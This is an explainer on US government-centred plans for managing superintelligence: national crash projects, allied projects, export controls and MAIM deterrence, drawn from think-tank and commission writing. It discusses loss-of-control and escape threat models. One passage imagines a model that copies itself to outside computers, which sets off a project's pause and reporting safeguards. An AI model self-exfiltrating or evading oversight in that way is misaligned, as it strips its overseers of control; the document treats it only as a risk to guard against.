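# Government-centred AI plans from national security think tanks and former officials

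## What a government-centred AI plan is and who writes one

Government-centred AI plans are proposals for managing the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence in which governments, rather than companies, markets or public movements, take the decisive actions. Many of the best known come from the United States. Some would have the state build the technology itself or threaten rivals' projects. Others would keep advanced chips out of rivals' hands or give security agencies power over private AI companies.

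The federal government formally took up that choice in October 2026, when President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The force has 120 days to recommend what the federal government's role should be, according to Wasinger and Yang (2026) in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*. The pairing is odd because the director runs the intelligence agencies while the FTC chairman polices competition and consumer protection, so the appointments alone do not settle whether Washington regards advanced AI as a security problem or a commercial one.

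### Terms and a test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all of them. Policy writers sometimes conflate the two. For example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Recommendations* to Congress define AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence.

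A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable AI models. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run those models. Compute is prominent in government plans because officials can count chips and stop them at a border, which is much harder to do with ideas.

A strategic monopoly is a lead in AI so large that one state could impose its will on all others. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call much the same thing a "decisive strategic advantage" and describe one route to it. A government project automates AI research, which speeds up progress until the project has a superintelligence. The government then uses the resulting military, economic or technological edge to shut down every competing project. Barnett and Scher think this would require several very uncertain conditions to hold, including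 that the AI does what its developers intend. Still, much of the case for putting governments in charge rests on the prospect of such a lead, whether an author hopes to win it or fears that somebody else will.

A plan is government-centred if only a state can take its decisive step, the one without which the rest of the plan fails. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, describes a letter that the US government sent to Anthropic that year. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could receive the company's Mythos and Fable models. According to the paper, Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality at short notice. A letter from a charity, trade association or protest movement could not have had that effect.

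Companies may still do most of the work in a plan that passes this test. The U.S.-China commission wants a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, in which private AI and data centre firms would receive multiyear contracts. But Congress would provide the money and the contracting authority, and the defence secretary would give the project's orders a priority rating. A safety pact among the labs fails the test. So does a call only for more research money, since donors and firms fund research too. Some cases are hard to classify, particularly long reports with dozens of recommendations, none of them clearly decisive.

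### Actor, instrument and rival

An AI plan can be classified by three separate features: which actor leads, which instrument that actor uses, and whether the plan treats rival states as opponents or partners. The term "Manhattan Project" blurs these distinctions because it suggests a government, a crash programme and a wartime enemy all at once. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

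In March 2025, former Google head Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warned that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence could backfire (Nolan 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*). They proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) instead, a form of deterrence in which states expect rivals to disable any AI project that threatens them. Like the U.S.-China commission, they put governments in the lead and assume that those governments are rivals, but they favour deterrence over a crash programme.

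Government-led plans can differ in their stance towards rival countries. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues want the United States, China and other countries to delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. This partnership is only partial, because the countries also deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction".

A plan can also target the owners of AI companies rather than foreign rivals. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), written from the American left by a critic of the security state, calls for the government to expropriate the AI companies. The plan passes the test because only a state can lawfully do that.

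### Who writes the plans

Many people who write government-centred plans work in or near the national security establishment, which consists of the defence, intelligence and foreign policy agencies and the contractors, think tanks and commissions that work for or advise them. These institutions differ a good deal in what they do and who funds them.

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation based in California, runs several federally funded research and development centres. Such a centre is a private body in a long-term partnership with a government agency, which sponsors its research. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, the partnership keeps the work aligned with government priorities, while the centre's independence allows objective analysis. Both may be true, but readers of any sponsored study can fairly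 ask how far the two conflict.

Defence-policy think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) draw funding from a wider mix of foundations, companies and governments. They publish reports, brief officials, and often employ people between government posts. CNAS (2025) says the purpose of its technology programme is research "to secure America’s edge in emerging technologies", while managing risks to security and democratic values. An author who joins the programme therefore starts from a national point of view before choosing a topic. Think tanks also convene commissions. The Atlantic Council (2026) published a report from one of its commissions in June, after eight months of work on how the United States could keep its lead.

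A commission created by Congress has a legal mandate and public money, which a think tank's commission lacks. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 and requires it to report every year on how trade with China affects American national security. That remit makes the commission very likely to treat AI as a US–China matter.

Private donors found organisations too. The main example is the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Schmidt launched in 2021 and which grew directly out of a congressional commission. Former officials also write under their own names. In *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (RealClearPolitics, 2026), former White House homeland security adviser Frances Townsend presents the new task force as a chance to strengthen national security.

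### The 2021 commission

Much of this writing follows a pattern that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) set with its final report in 2021. Congress created the commission through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 and chose its national security focus. NSCAI's *Preface* quotes the commission's task, which was to advance AI so as to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States". The law also listed ethics, workforce training and international cooperation among the subjects to examine.

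NSCAI's list shows that the armed services and intelligence committees of the two houses appointed eight of its 15 commissioners, the Defense Department two, and the commerce committees and Commerce Department the other five. Defence and intelligence bodies therefore chose ten of the 15, but the commissioners had mixed backgrounds. NSCAI's *Appendix F* lists a former deputy defence secretary who had also run CNAS (Robert Work, the vice chair), a former head of research for the intelligence agencies, and executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Google. Amazon's cloud chief was also a member, and Schmidt was the chair. Any explanation of the report based on the commissioners' ties has to consider commercial ties as well as military ones.

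NSCAI's *Final Report* urged the government to do the following, among much else:

- make the armed forces ready to use AI across their missions by 2025;
- create a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, under the vice president;
- double non-defence spending on AI research each year until it reached $32 billion a year by 2026;
- build a national research infrastructure that would give more scientists access to compute and data;
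- stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, and coordinate export controls on chipmaking equipment with allies.

Schmidt and Work, the chair and vice chair, put the cost of the chips at about $35 billion in federal investment and incentives. They stated the purpose in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*: "We must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". This is race framing, which means describing AI development as a contest that either the United States or China will win.

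The commissioners also wanted the United States to seek commitments from Russia and China that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to set up talks with competitors on how AI affects stability in a crisis. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because they thought it was neither feasible nor in the American interest. Schmidt and Work thought the country could also race "together with partners" on goals such as finding vaccines. The executive summary does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The recommendations concern drones, cyberattacks, surveillance, chips and budgets. Later authors also looked to the government to act and proposed several of the same policy tools, but applied them to AGI or superintelligence.

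Some of the commission's recommendations became law before its final report appeared, because it sent proposals to Congress as it worked. When it disbanded in October 2021, it counted more than 19 of them in the defence act for fiscal 2021, ExecutiveGov (2021) reported. The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022) judged that the final report "heavily influenced" the bill on competition with China that Congress was negotiating in 2022. The CHIPS and Science Act, which funded American chipmaking, followed that August. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China that October, then tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. These steps fit the commission's advice, but that does not prove the advice produced them, since worry about Chinese technology was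 widespread in Washington by then.

Other recommendations stalled. In 2023 Yll Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, was still asking senators for the $32 billion, the White House council and the research infrastructure, by then called the National AI Research Resource (*Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*). The resource has since supported more than 600 research teams, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, and a 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress contains a subtitle on it.

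Bajraktari spoke for SCSP, where the commission's team had carried on with Schmidt's own money, Miller (2021) reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*. SCSP's launch statement, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), lists a board of national security leaders that included Work and other former senior officials. The privacy group EPIC calls the project a "privatized version" of the commission. The description is unfriendly but hard to fault on continuity, since Bajraktari himself told the senators that SCSP was carrying forward the commission's mission. Accountability did change, because NSCAI, as a federal advisory committee, had to deliberate in public and answer freedom of information requests, and a private nonprofit does not.

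### How many ways a state can lead

Barnett and Scher wrote their 2025 paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. They sort the possible responses to advanced AI into four types.

In a US National Project, the American government secures the labs, restricts exports and then races to build superintelligence in order to control AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher took the idea from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

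"Threat of Sabotage" is a broader term for situations like Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which great powers keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to attack each other's projects. This works only while each side can see what the other is doing and can attack before the other gains a decisive lead.

Barnett and Scher favour Off Switch and Halt, in which countries would first build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use them for a moratorium that might last decades. In Light-Touch, companies keep developing AI with little interference. Barnett and Scher described this as close to the world of 2025 and doubted that it could last, because governments would step in once AI mattered to national security. The licence letter to Anthropic a year later is the kind of intervention they expected.

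They rate how high each major risk is under the arrangements. "Lock-in" means the world gets permanently stuck with something bad, such as a global dictatorship.

| Arrangement | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |

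All four plans except Light-Touch depend on steps that only states can take. These three are all rated low for misuse risk, because fewer people get hold of dangerous systems when governments restrict them. Their ratings for war risk differ sharply, depending on each plan's stance towards rivals. The fact that a plan puts the state in charge is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

Barnett and Scher based the ratings on their own judgement, including their view that superintelligence built soon would escape human control by default. A reader who thinks control is easier would rate the National Project lower than "High" in the first column. The two researchers rated general descriptions of the arrangements, so the row for the Halt assumes that it works. They concede that a Halt would be difficult to bring about, and the table does not rate a moratorium that China or the United States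 joins and then secretly breaks.

### Ties, prediction and cause

A tie is a documented link between an author and the defence or policy establishment: past office, employment, funding, contracts or a seat on a commission. Interviewing officials for a report or addressing recommendations to them does not create a tie. A tie is not an argument against a plan, because an author's past job at the Pentagon, for example, does not affect whether an export control they propose will slow a rival's progress.

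A tie may, however, predict a plan's contents, meaning that knowing about the tie makes an outsider more likely to guess them correctly. It can do this even if it didn't cause those contents. Suppose 50 of 100 AI plans are by authors with ties. The figures below are invented, and each cell gives the number of government-centred plans.

| Subject of the plan | Authors with a tie | Authors without a tie |
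|---|---|---|
| War, espionage or chips | 36 of 40 | 9 of 10 |
| Anything else | 2 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
| All plans | 38 of 50 | 17 of 50 |

Without information about the author, the chance that a plan is government-centred is 55 in 100. This rises to 76% (38 in 50) if the author has a tie.

Within each row, the share of government-centred plans is the same with or without a tie. It is 90% for plans about war, espionage or chips and 20% for the rest. Once the guesser knows a plan's subject, knowing about the tie doesn't improve the guess. In this imaginary world, people with ties mostly write about security, and nearly everyone who writes about security turns to the state. A job at the Pentagon could still affect what an author chooses to write about, but it would not make a plan on a given subject more likely to be government-centred.

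If the top row had shown 36 of 40 against 5 of 10, there would still have been a gap among authors writing on the same subject. The job might have shaped their views, or the agencies might have hired people who already held them, and a table like this cannot show which.

An author's ties also do little to help predict the type of plan when almost every plan is government-centred. If 95 of the 100 plans were, someone who guessed "government-centred" every time would be wrong only five times, without looking up any author. Plans for superintelligence may be close to this. Ackerman opposes the security state but still turns to state action, and Barnett and Scher turn to it because they fear extinction. An author's ties might then be less useful for predicting whether the author turns to the state than for predicting which instrument the author picks and whether the author treats China as an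 opponent or a partner.

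## A government project to build superintelligence

The most direct way for a state to take charge of superintelligence is to build it. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's November annual report to Congress, makes a crash programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI its first recommendation. The recommendation includes multiyear contracts for private firms and a "DX" priority rating, the Pentagon's highest, for AI supplies, but little other detail. The commissioners set no budget or deadline, chose no agency to run the programme, and did not say what the government should do with AGI once it had it.

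Their case rested on first-mover advantage, the idea that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power. But their evidence on AI mostly shows an American lead. The United States was ahead in most of the building blocks, including advanced chips, total compute and models. Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and Alibaba's chairman said Chinese AI developers were at least two years behind American ones. However, some analysts thought two Chinese models had roughly caught up with GPT-4 by June 2024, and the Chinese state had put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014.

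This is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI, which its government has said openly since 2017, but not that China was racing to AGI. The commissioners used the term "AGI" only when recommending that the United States race to it, but one of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards it. The chapter also refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, which raises doubts about whether anyone with technical knowledge had checked it closely.

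Two commissioners defended the idea to Axios in February 2025, weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised American observers with a cheap and capable model. Michael Kuiken, who had first put the proposal to his colleagues, said the United States should assume that China could surprise it at any time, and he did not want to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China had pulled ahead. DeepSeek's model supported his view of China's abilities but revealed much less about China's aims, and assuming the worst would justify a race against any capable rival, whatever the evidence.

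Axios also asked about the danger of losing control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way, but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. His answer concerns who should own an AGI that can be controlled, so it does not address the danger Axios asked about.

### Legal authority, chips and staff

Kuiken expected the government to work through contracts with industry, as it had for the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. The main legal tool would probably be the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct parts of private industry for national defence. Under the Act's priorities system, an agency can rate an order DO or DX. A company must normally accept a rated order and fill it before unrated ones, and DX orders take priority over DO orders.

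If Nvidia has promised its next 100,000 chips to a cloud company and a DX order then arrives for 60,000, the project gets 60,000 and the cloud company gets 40,000 and waits for the rest. The rating puts the project ahead of other buyers but does not increase the supply of chips. It also does not bind foreign firms such as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips. The Act exempts employment contracts, so the government could not use it to make a researcher join the project.

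The same law contains a stronger power. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the president may control how the market distributes materials, services and facilities essential to defence. By taking most of the available compute, a government project could in effect end frontier training everywhere else without nationalising any company. She adds that it is disputed whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

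Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reads the Act more narrowly, as a way to put government orders first. He thinks the US government would want the companies as willing partners in any case. Buying them at market price would cost trillions of dollars. Expropriating them would meet strong legal and political opposition and could crash the stock market, since much of its value depends on companies profiting from AI.

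The best-known account of how a government project to build superintelligence might form is Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that AI will begin to automate software engineering and other office work, and that something will then alarm the government, perhaps a model that helps novices make bioweapons or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs. The labs then agree, more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), to merge. Their joint venture with the cloud companies and the government deals with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A few hundred researchers move to a secure site, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the project is under way by 2027 or 2028.

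Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a prediction, not a recommendation, but the chapter reads like both because he also calls the project the only sane option. He does not expect the government to run it well at first. The American atomic bomb effort also started poorly. Enrico Fermi received only about $6,000 for his early work on the chain reaction, and in 1941 American officials spent months ignoring a British finding that a bomb was inevitable.

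### What a Manhattan-sized budget would buy

According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, the original project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak. The American economy now produces roughly $30.5 trillion a year, so the same share today would be:

0.004 × $30.5 trillion = $122 billion a year

The Apollo programme peaked at about twice the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, or $244 billion. The trillion-dollar computing cluster Aschenbrenner describes would cost far more than either, at 3.3% of a year's GDP, or as much as eight years of the Manhattan Project at its peak spending.

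Private companies already spend on AI at the scale of the Manhattan Project. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* estimates that the project's peak spending, 0.4% of GDP, would be about $100 billion a year today, roughly the yearly investment committed to Stargate, the data centre venture of OpenAI and its partners. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are building data centres too, so a government that spent at that rate would be one of several large spenders.

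The same budget can be converted into compute. Epoch AI uses the price of Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar. If all the money went on such chips, the project would have:

122 × 10⁹ dollars × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ = 2.7 × 10²¹ operations per second

That is about 2.7 million H100s. If they trained a single model for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 9 × 10²⁷ operations, some 460 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Belfield thought a training run more than 20 times larger than this one would be possible by 2030. Newer chips perform more operations per dollar than the H100, so a real project would get more computing power from the same budget, but so would its private competitors.

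Money is therefore a weak argument for a government project, and pooling chips is a better one. Several American labs each train separate models on their own share of the chips, and a merged project could use all of those chips to train one model.

### Security and control

Advocates put more weight on the threat of espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's work on how to secure such a programme, describes every American frontier lab as almost certainly penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. Aschenbrenner thinks security alone makes a government project necessary. If China can copy a finished model, neither an American lead nor the care an American lab took over safety is worth anything.

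The labs' security was certainly weak when he wrote. RAND rates the protection of AI models on a five-level scale. Belfield reports that in 2024 no company had reached level three, which is roughly what it takes to stop a criminal gang. Stopping a determined state requires level four or five. Companies are unlikely to go that far unless the government makes their competitors do the same.

Strict security rules would burden the staff. Many secure government sites employ only citizens and reject people with close friends or relatives in hostile countries. Employees may need permission to travel to a conference, and they work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. Belfield expects such rules to slow research and make hiring much harder. The rules can also fail, as they did in the original Manhattan Project, where Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship, was perhaps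 the most damaging of several Soviet spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* likewise concedes that a national project would be hard to secure. A merged lab would also put every important secret in one place.

Aschenbrenner fears that a chief executive with a private superintelligence could overthrow the government. He would rather have the government control it and rely on the constitution, the courts and officers who refuse illegal orders, which have long restrained the American military. He also wants the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials, because in the 1940s even the vice president did not know about the atomic bomb. This is a reasonable case against private control, but those institutions have never had to restrain a president who commands a superintelligence.

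Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a centralised project should exist. She interviewed experts on AI safety and governance, then designed seven safety features for such a project. To see how the features work together, suppose a new model sets off an alarm by unexpectedly learning to copy itself to outside computers.

1. The technical staff must report it. They also report on a fixed schedule, perhaps quarterly, and each time the project scales up its compute by a set amount.
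2. The report travels on an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year of operation CRITIC cut the time for such news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.
3. The project's leaders, an internal audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team all receive it. Staff who disagree with the response have a protected way to dissent, with a representative who keeps them anonymous.
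4. Either the technical staff or the leadership can trigger a pause.
5. Work resumes only after the developers have made a positive case that it is safe. A board of technical experts must approve key decisions, such as training a new model, under legal authority from Congress.

The project also has a geopolitics division that prepares for events such as a Chinese breakthrough or the theft of a model, and a team that develops ways to verify an international agreement. The board limits how much authority AI systems receive when they carry out research themselves.

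The design is sensible, but it depends on leaders who are willing to stop. An order to pause might arrive at the same time as an intelligence report that China is a few weeks behind. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises this problem and asks the leadership to keep open the option of abandoning the race. That would be difficult in a programme like the commission's, which Congress would have created to race.

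### Adding allies

Belfield's alternative is a public-private partnership led by the United States and joined by allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He ranks three types of project on seven qualities, with 1 as the best.

| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
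| Avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and they do not show how far apart the options are. For example, an allied project might be slightly more peaceful than a national one but much less feasible.

The partners would start small, committing in advance to buy the next generation of AI chips, building one cluster and training one frontier model. If that went well, they would do the same with each new generation of chips, every year or two. Later, chipmakers would sell their best products to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership. This would give private labs good reason to join, so no law would need to ban them from training their own models. In the last phase, the partnership would negotiate with adversaries and might accept arms-control inspections.

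Allies would bring money and some leverage, because the supply chain for advanced chips runs through the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. They could also make the project less frightening. A president could order a surprise attack using a secret national AI, but it would be hard to persuade half a dozen governments to agree to one without the plan leaking.

These partners would have little power, however. Belfield expects Washington to consult them but make the final decisions, with the clusters on American soil and guarded by American agencies. Aschenbrenner also wants allies, and his model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. That precedent is discouraging for the junior partner, because the United States denied Britain access to the bomb after the war.

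The top rank for peacefulness also seems generous. China would remain outside a coalition that controlled nearly all the world's advanced chips. China might find that coalition more predictable than a purely American project, but it would also be a stronger opponent.

### Whether racing pays

In Aschenbrenner's plan, an American lead would let the project delay its next model by a few months if the evidence on safety looked bad, and still be ahead. Superintelligence would then help to defend the country against new weapons. The US government would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects, and would enforce this arrangement if necessary.

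In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks call a project of this kind a monopoly strategy. They object that it relies on rivals accepting lasting inferiority when those rivals could sabotage it instead. They prefer deterrence through MAIM.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, starts from a premise held by advocates of a race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. It argues that the same advantage would make the race dangerous. China would have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded, both sides would have a reason to neglect safety, and whoever controlled the finished system could use it against democracy at home. An advocate could reply that the advantage might be large without being decisive. That would make the race safer, but it would also weaken the case for a crash programme.

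*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma before arguing against it. Each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing therefore scores higher whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0, so this case for racing doesn't depend on whether China is really racing.

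The two philosophers think this picture leaves out most of the danger. The effect is easy to see with some invented figures. Suppose any race costs both countries 1.5 points, because an AI that escapes control harms everyone. Suppose also that the cost doubles to 3 points when both race, because both cut corners. The American payoffs become:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3 | −1.5 |
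| United States races | 2.5 | −1 |

Now the United States does best by copying China. If *p* is the probability that China races, racing is the better choice when:

2.5(1 − *p*) − *p* > 3(1 − *p*) − 1.5*p*

This simplifies to *p* > 0.5, so the United States should race only if it thinks China probably will. The threshold depends on the assumptions. If a second racer adds no further danger, it falls to 0.2, and a fairly modest suspicion that China will race would be enough to start one. Katzke and Futerman call this kind of situation a trust dilemma.

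Evidence about China's intentions matters a great deal in this version, and the commission offered very little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that a country can influence whether its opponent races, and a public American crash programme would probably make a Chinese one more likely.

The two returned to the subject with a third colleague in October 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers. The first is that the United States might lose the race. The second is war. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could misjudge the other's strength, and a country that thought it was falling behind might hand nuclear decisions to machines. Tension over Taiwan, where many AI chips are made, would make a crisis more dangerous.

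The three are cautious about predicting a preventive attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power's data centres over apparently harmless research. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might seem just as threatening.

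Loss of control is the third danger and, in their view, potentially the worst. A race leaves less time and money for safety research and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it. Secrecy would also limit public debate about the risks.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the American lead Aschenbrenner proposes would solve this. He has to assume that China would not attack first, that Washington could later intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable consequences, and that American leaders would want to use their lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has talked of global AI dominance and shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would pursue the goals its designers intended.

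Aschenbrenner's main reply is that the alternative is worse. Without a government project, he argues, private labs would race one another under commercial pressure, with security too weak to keep China from getting their models. He thinks regulation would be too slow for a crisis that changes every week. He has a point about the labs, since merging them would end the race between American companies, even if it intensified the race with China.

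Supporters of racing can also argue, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves set out, that safety researchers need to study the most capable models, so slowing AI down would also slow their work. This is a reason to continue some frontier research, but it does not show that the research has to move as fast as possible.

Whether China is racing to build superintelligence remains disputed. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also cite contrary evidence, a 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. None of this is conclusive, because a secret programme would leave little public trace. But the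 commission's proposal seems to treat a Chinese race as nearly certain, which this evidence does not support.

Rendall and colleagues want the United States to do more safety research, alone or with China, and share the results. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains when a rival loses control of its weapons or its AI.

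### What Washington has done since

The government has adopted the commission's language more readily than its proposals. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, but the administration has also let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States is not consistently racing either.

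The closest thing to a national project is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform. Researchers are to use the platform to train AI models for science and automate parts of their experiments, with private companies as partners. The priority fields include nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors.

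Genesis aims to speed up scientific discovery, whereas the commission proposed a project to acquire AGI. The order also gives AI supplies no DX rating. An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the mission depends on funding from Congress. Genesis leaves the frontier labs as separate, competing companies that own their best models, while Aschenbrenner's project would have absorbed the labs.

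His forecast could still come true, because he expected the project to begin between late 2026 and 2028. Some of the alarm he predicted has occurred, but so far the government has responded mainly by intervening in private companies, as with the licence letter to Anthropic. The Super Intelligence Force is due to make its recommendations in early 2027 and could propose a government project.

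## Deterring rivals by threatening to disable their AI projects

In their March 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang prefer mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to a national superintelligence project. MAIM depends on great powers making it known that they will disable any AI project that threatens their survival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists and to keep the United States competitive, but deterrence is the "linchpin" of their strategy, as RAND's Michael Mazarr put it early in 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

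### The argument

1. A rival's superintelligence threatens other states whether or not the rival can control it. A state in control could develop weapons or missile defences that overcome nuclear deterrence. If it lost control, the AI could endanger everyone.
2. The threatened states will therefore act before the project succeeds.
3. They are able to, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres, a fragile chip supply chain and companies with lax security.
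4. So no state can expect to finish a bid for strategic monopoly, and a state that understands this has little reason to begin one.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defended the argument that September against half a year of criticism. Some critics had doubted the first premise because American and Chinese labs are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the decisive jump to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the AI research with little human oversight. A project working at that speed could turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close. They add that promises would not help much, since Russia would not be reassured if the United States said its superintelligence was for peaceful use.

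Other critics doubted that leaders would see the danger in time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spy agencies routinely watch rival technology and cyber commands routinely prepare attacks on it. That is a good reason to think the means will be ready, but a much weaker reason to think a president or a general secretary would use them against a nuclear power.

The paper both predicts MAIM and recommends it, which has confused the debate. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt expect MAIM to become the default and also describe it as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and restrict the ambitions of rivals. Beijing would probably see a deterrent with that purpose as less mutual than the full name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, implies.

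### The ladder and how to get off it

The escalation ladder starts with covert sabotage, followed by open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on AI infrastructure, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The rival has a chance to back down after each step.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think an unmanaged version of this standoff would be dangerous, so they propose ways to steady it:

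- Governments tell one another which projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond, and keep revising this in talks.
- They put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- They avoid fortifying AI projects so heavily that rivals see the fortification as preparation for a breakout.
- They open data centres to inspection, with help from AI, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from a consumer chatbot service.

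The advice on fortification conflicts with the usual advice on security. Aschenbrenner wants American labs secure enough to keep China out. But Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate, advises people who prefer MAIM to an American race against pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker security would let China see what the labs were doing and disrupt them without missiles, but it would also let China copy a finished model. A defender of the paper, replying online to two of its critics, suggested that theft is arguably a form of maiming too because it narrows the gap between the two countries, though an American official might find that hard to accept.

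MAIM is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. They argue that wary governments would never accept a voluntary halt without a system to detect and stop cheating, and that the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to build one. As Delaney describes the hoped-for outcome, the United States and China then raise their AI capabilities slowly and together, still under the threat of attack. Barnett and Scher add that such a standoff might arise without an agreement, because countries could police themselves to avoid provoking one another.

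### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return, but the two work quite differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What is threatened | The attacker's cities and people | The rival's AI project, and more if the conflict escalates |
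| What the other side can see | Incoming missiles, in time to respond | Data centres and chips, but not reliably what the AI can do |
| What triggers the threat | A nuclear attack | A judgement that a project has become too dangerous |
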